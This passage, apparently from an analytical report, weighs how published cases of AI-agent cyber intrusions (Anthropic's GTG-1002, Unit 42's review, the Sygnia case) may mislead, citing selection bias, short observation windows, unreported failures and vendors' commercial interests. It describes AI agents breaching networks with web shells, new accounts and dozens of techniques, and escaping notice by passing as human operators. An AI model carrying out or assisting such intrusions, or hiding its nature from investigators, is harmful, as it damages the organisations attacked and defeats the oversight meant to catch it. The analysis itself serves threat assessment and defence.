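A quiet agent can stay out of these records because nobody notices the intrusion or because whoever notices it mistakes the agent for a person. Suppose agents run 100 intrusions, 20 of them carelessly, and investigators recognise an agent in half of the careless ones and one in twenty of the careful ones. They would find ten careless cases and four careful ones. Careless intrusions would then make up about 71% of the published cases but only 20% of all the intrusions.

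The published cases fit this pattern. One agent exposed its own files, others labelled their scripts, and two attackers demanded money from their victims. The record therefore probably makes agents look noisier than they are. It may also make them look faster, since speed is one of the signs that reveal them.

The record of these intrusions is also too short to include long stays. An intrusion that began on 1 July 2026 could have lasted at most 146 days by the time Unit 42 published its review on 24 November, far less than the year or more that some human intruders have stayed. If agents are now keeping access for that long, most of the evidence will appear in 2027 or later.

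The reports also leave out failed attacks. Only Anthropic's gives the number of targets the attackers chose, roughly 30, and most of those seem not to have been breached. Without such a number for the other campaigns, nobody can calculate how often agents succeed.

### Beside the human records

The agents used familiar techniques. Web shells and new accounts each appeared in at least a tenth of Mandiant's 2025 cases. Agents or their operators used one or the other in GTG-1002, the Sygnia case and Unit 42's review. Elektrine says that everything in the Sygnia case matched behaviour already in MITRE's catalogue.

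The "more than 50" techniques in the ten-hour breach are harder to compare with human intrusions, because Mandiant's table doesn't show how many techniques a typical intruder used. Unit 42 identifies only six of the techniques, including one sub-technique. If the total counts both techniques and sub-techniques, it will be higher than a count of techniques alone. For comparison, the agents that imitated state-linked groups used 16 to 41 techniques in the simulated company network.

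None of the reports gives a breakout time or a dwell time in the usual sense. Their totals of ten hours, 72 hours or 12 days end when the attacker finished, when the activity stopped, or at a point the investigators chose. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* adds a campaign in Taiwan that took more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. All of these durations are much longer than CrowdStrike's 29-minute average breakout time, but they cover far more of the intrusion. They are shorter than many recorded stays by human intruders, but that can also be because the attacker wanted to be quick.

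### How common these intrusions are

Some of the intruders in the human records already had help from AI. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says that all attackers probably now use it "in some capacity". That use could be only translating an e-mail, so it doesn't mean that an AI agent ran the intrusion.

GTG-1002 is consistent with Mandiant's judgement that breaches in 2025 were not the direct result of AI, because a handful of intrusions would be hard to notice among the hundreds Mandiant investigated. Kutscher adds that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures, but such failures and AI can both contribute to the same breach. In the ten-hour breach, for example, the agents got as far as they did because someone had left passwords in the company's code.

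Unit 42 has also been cautious about how common these attacks are. In Unit 42's outlook, one of its specialists described fully autonomous attacks as an emerging capability, and IT Brew, reporting on a campaign that Unit 42 had uncovered, passed on a reminder that AI attacks were still rare. The count of more than ten campaigns in three months shows that such attacks now happen repeatedly, but it doesn't measure their share of all intrusions.

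These firms have a commercial interest in what they report. The page that carries Dekel and Fakterman's review lists 15 Palo Alto Networks products and services above the text, and in The Jerusalem Post the two researchers call AI-based security systems the only effective defence. Anthropic also recommends AI for defence, but its report is more credible where it discloses the misuse of its own product and describes Claude's mistakes. A commercial interest doesn't make the recorded times wrong, but it matters more for claims that outsiders can't check, such as how long people would have needed.
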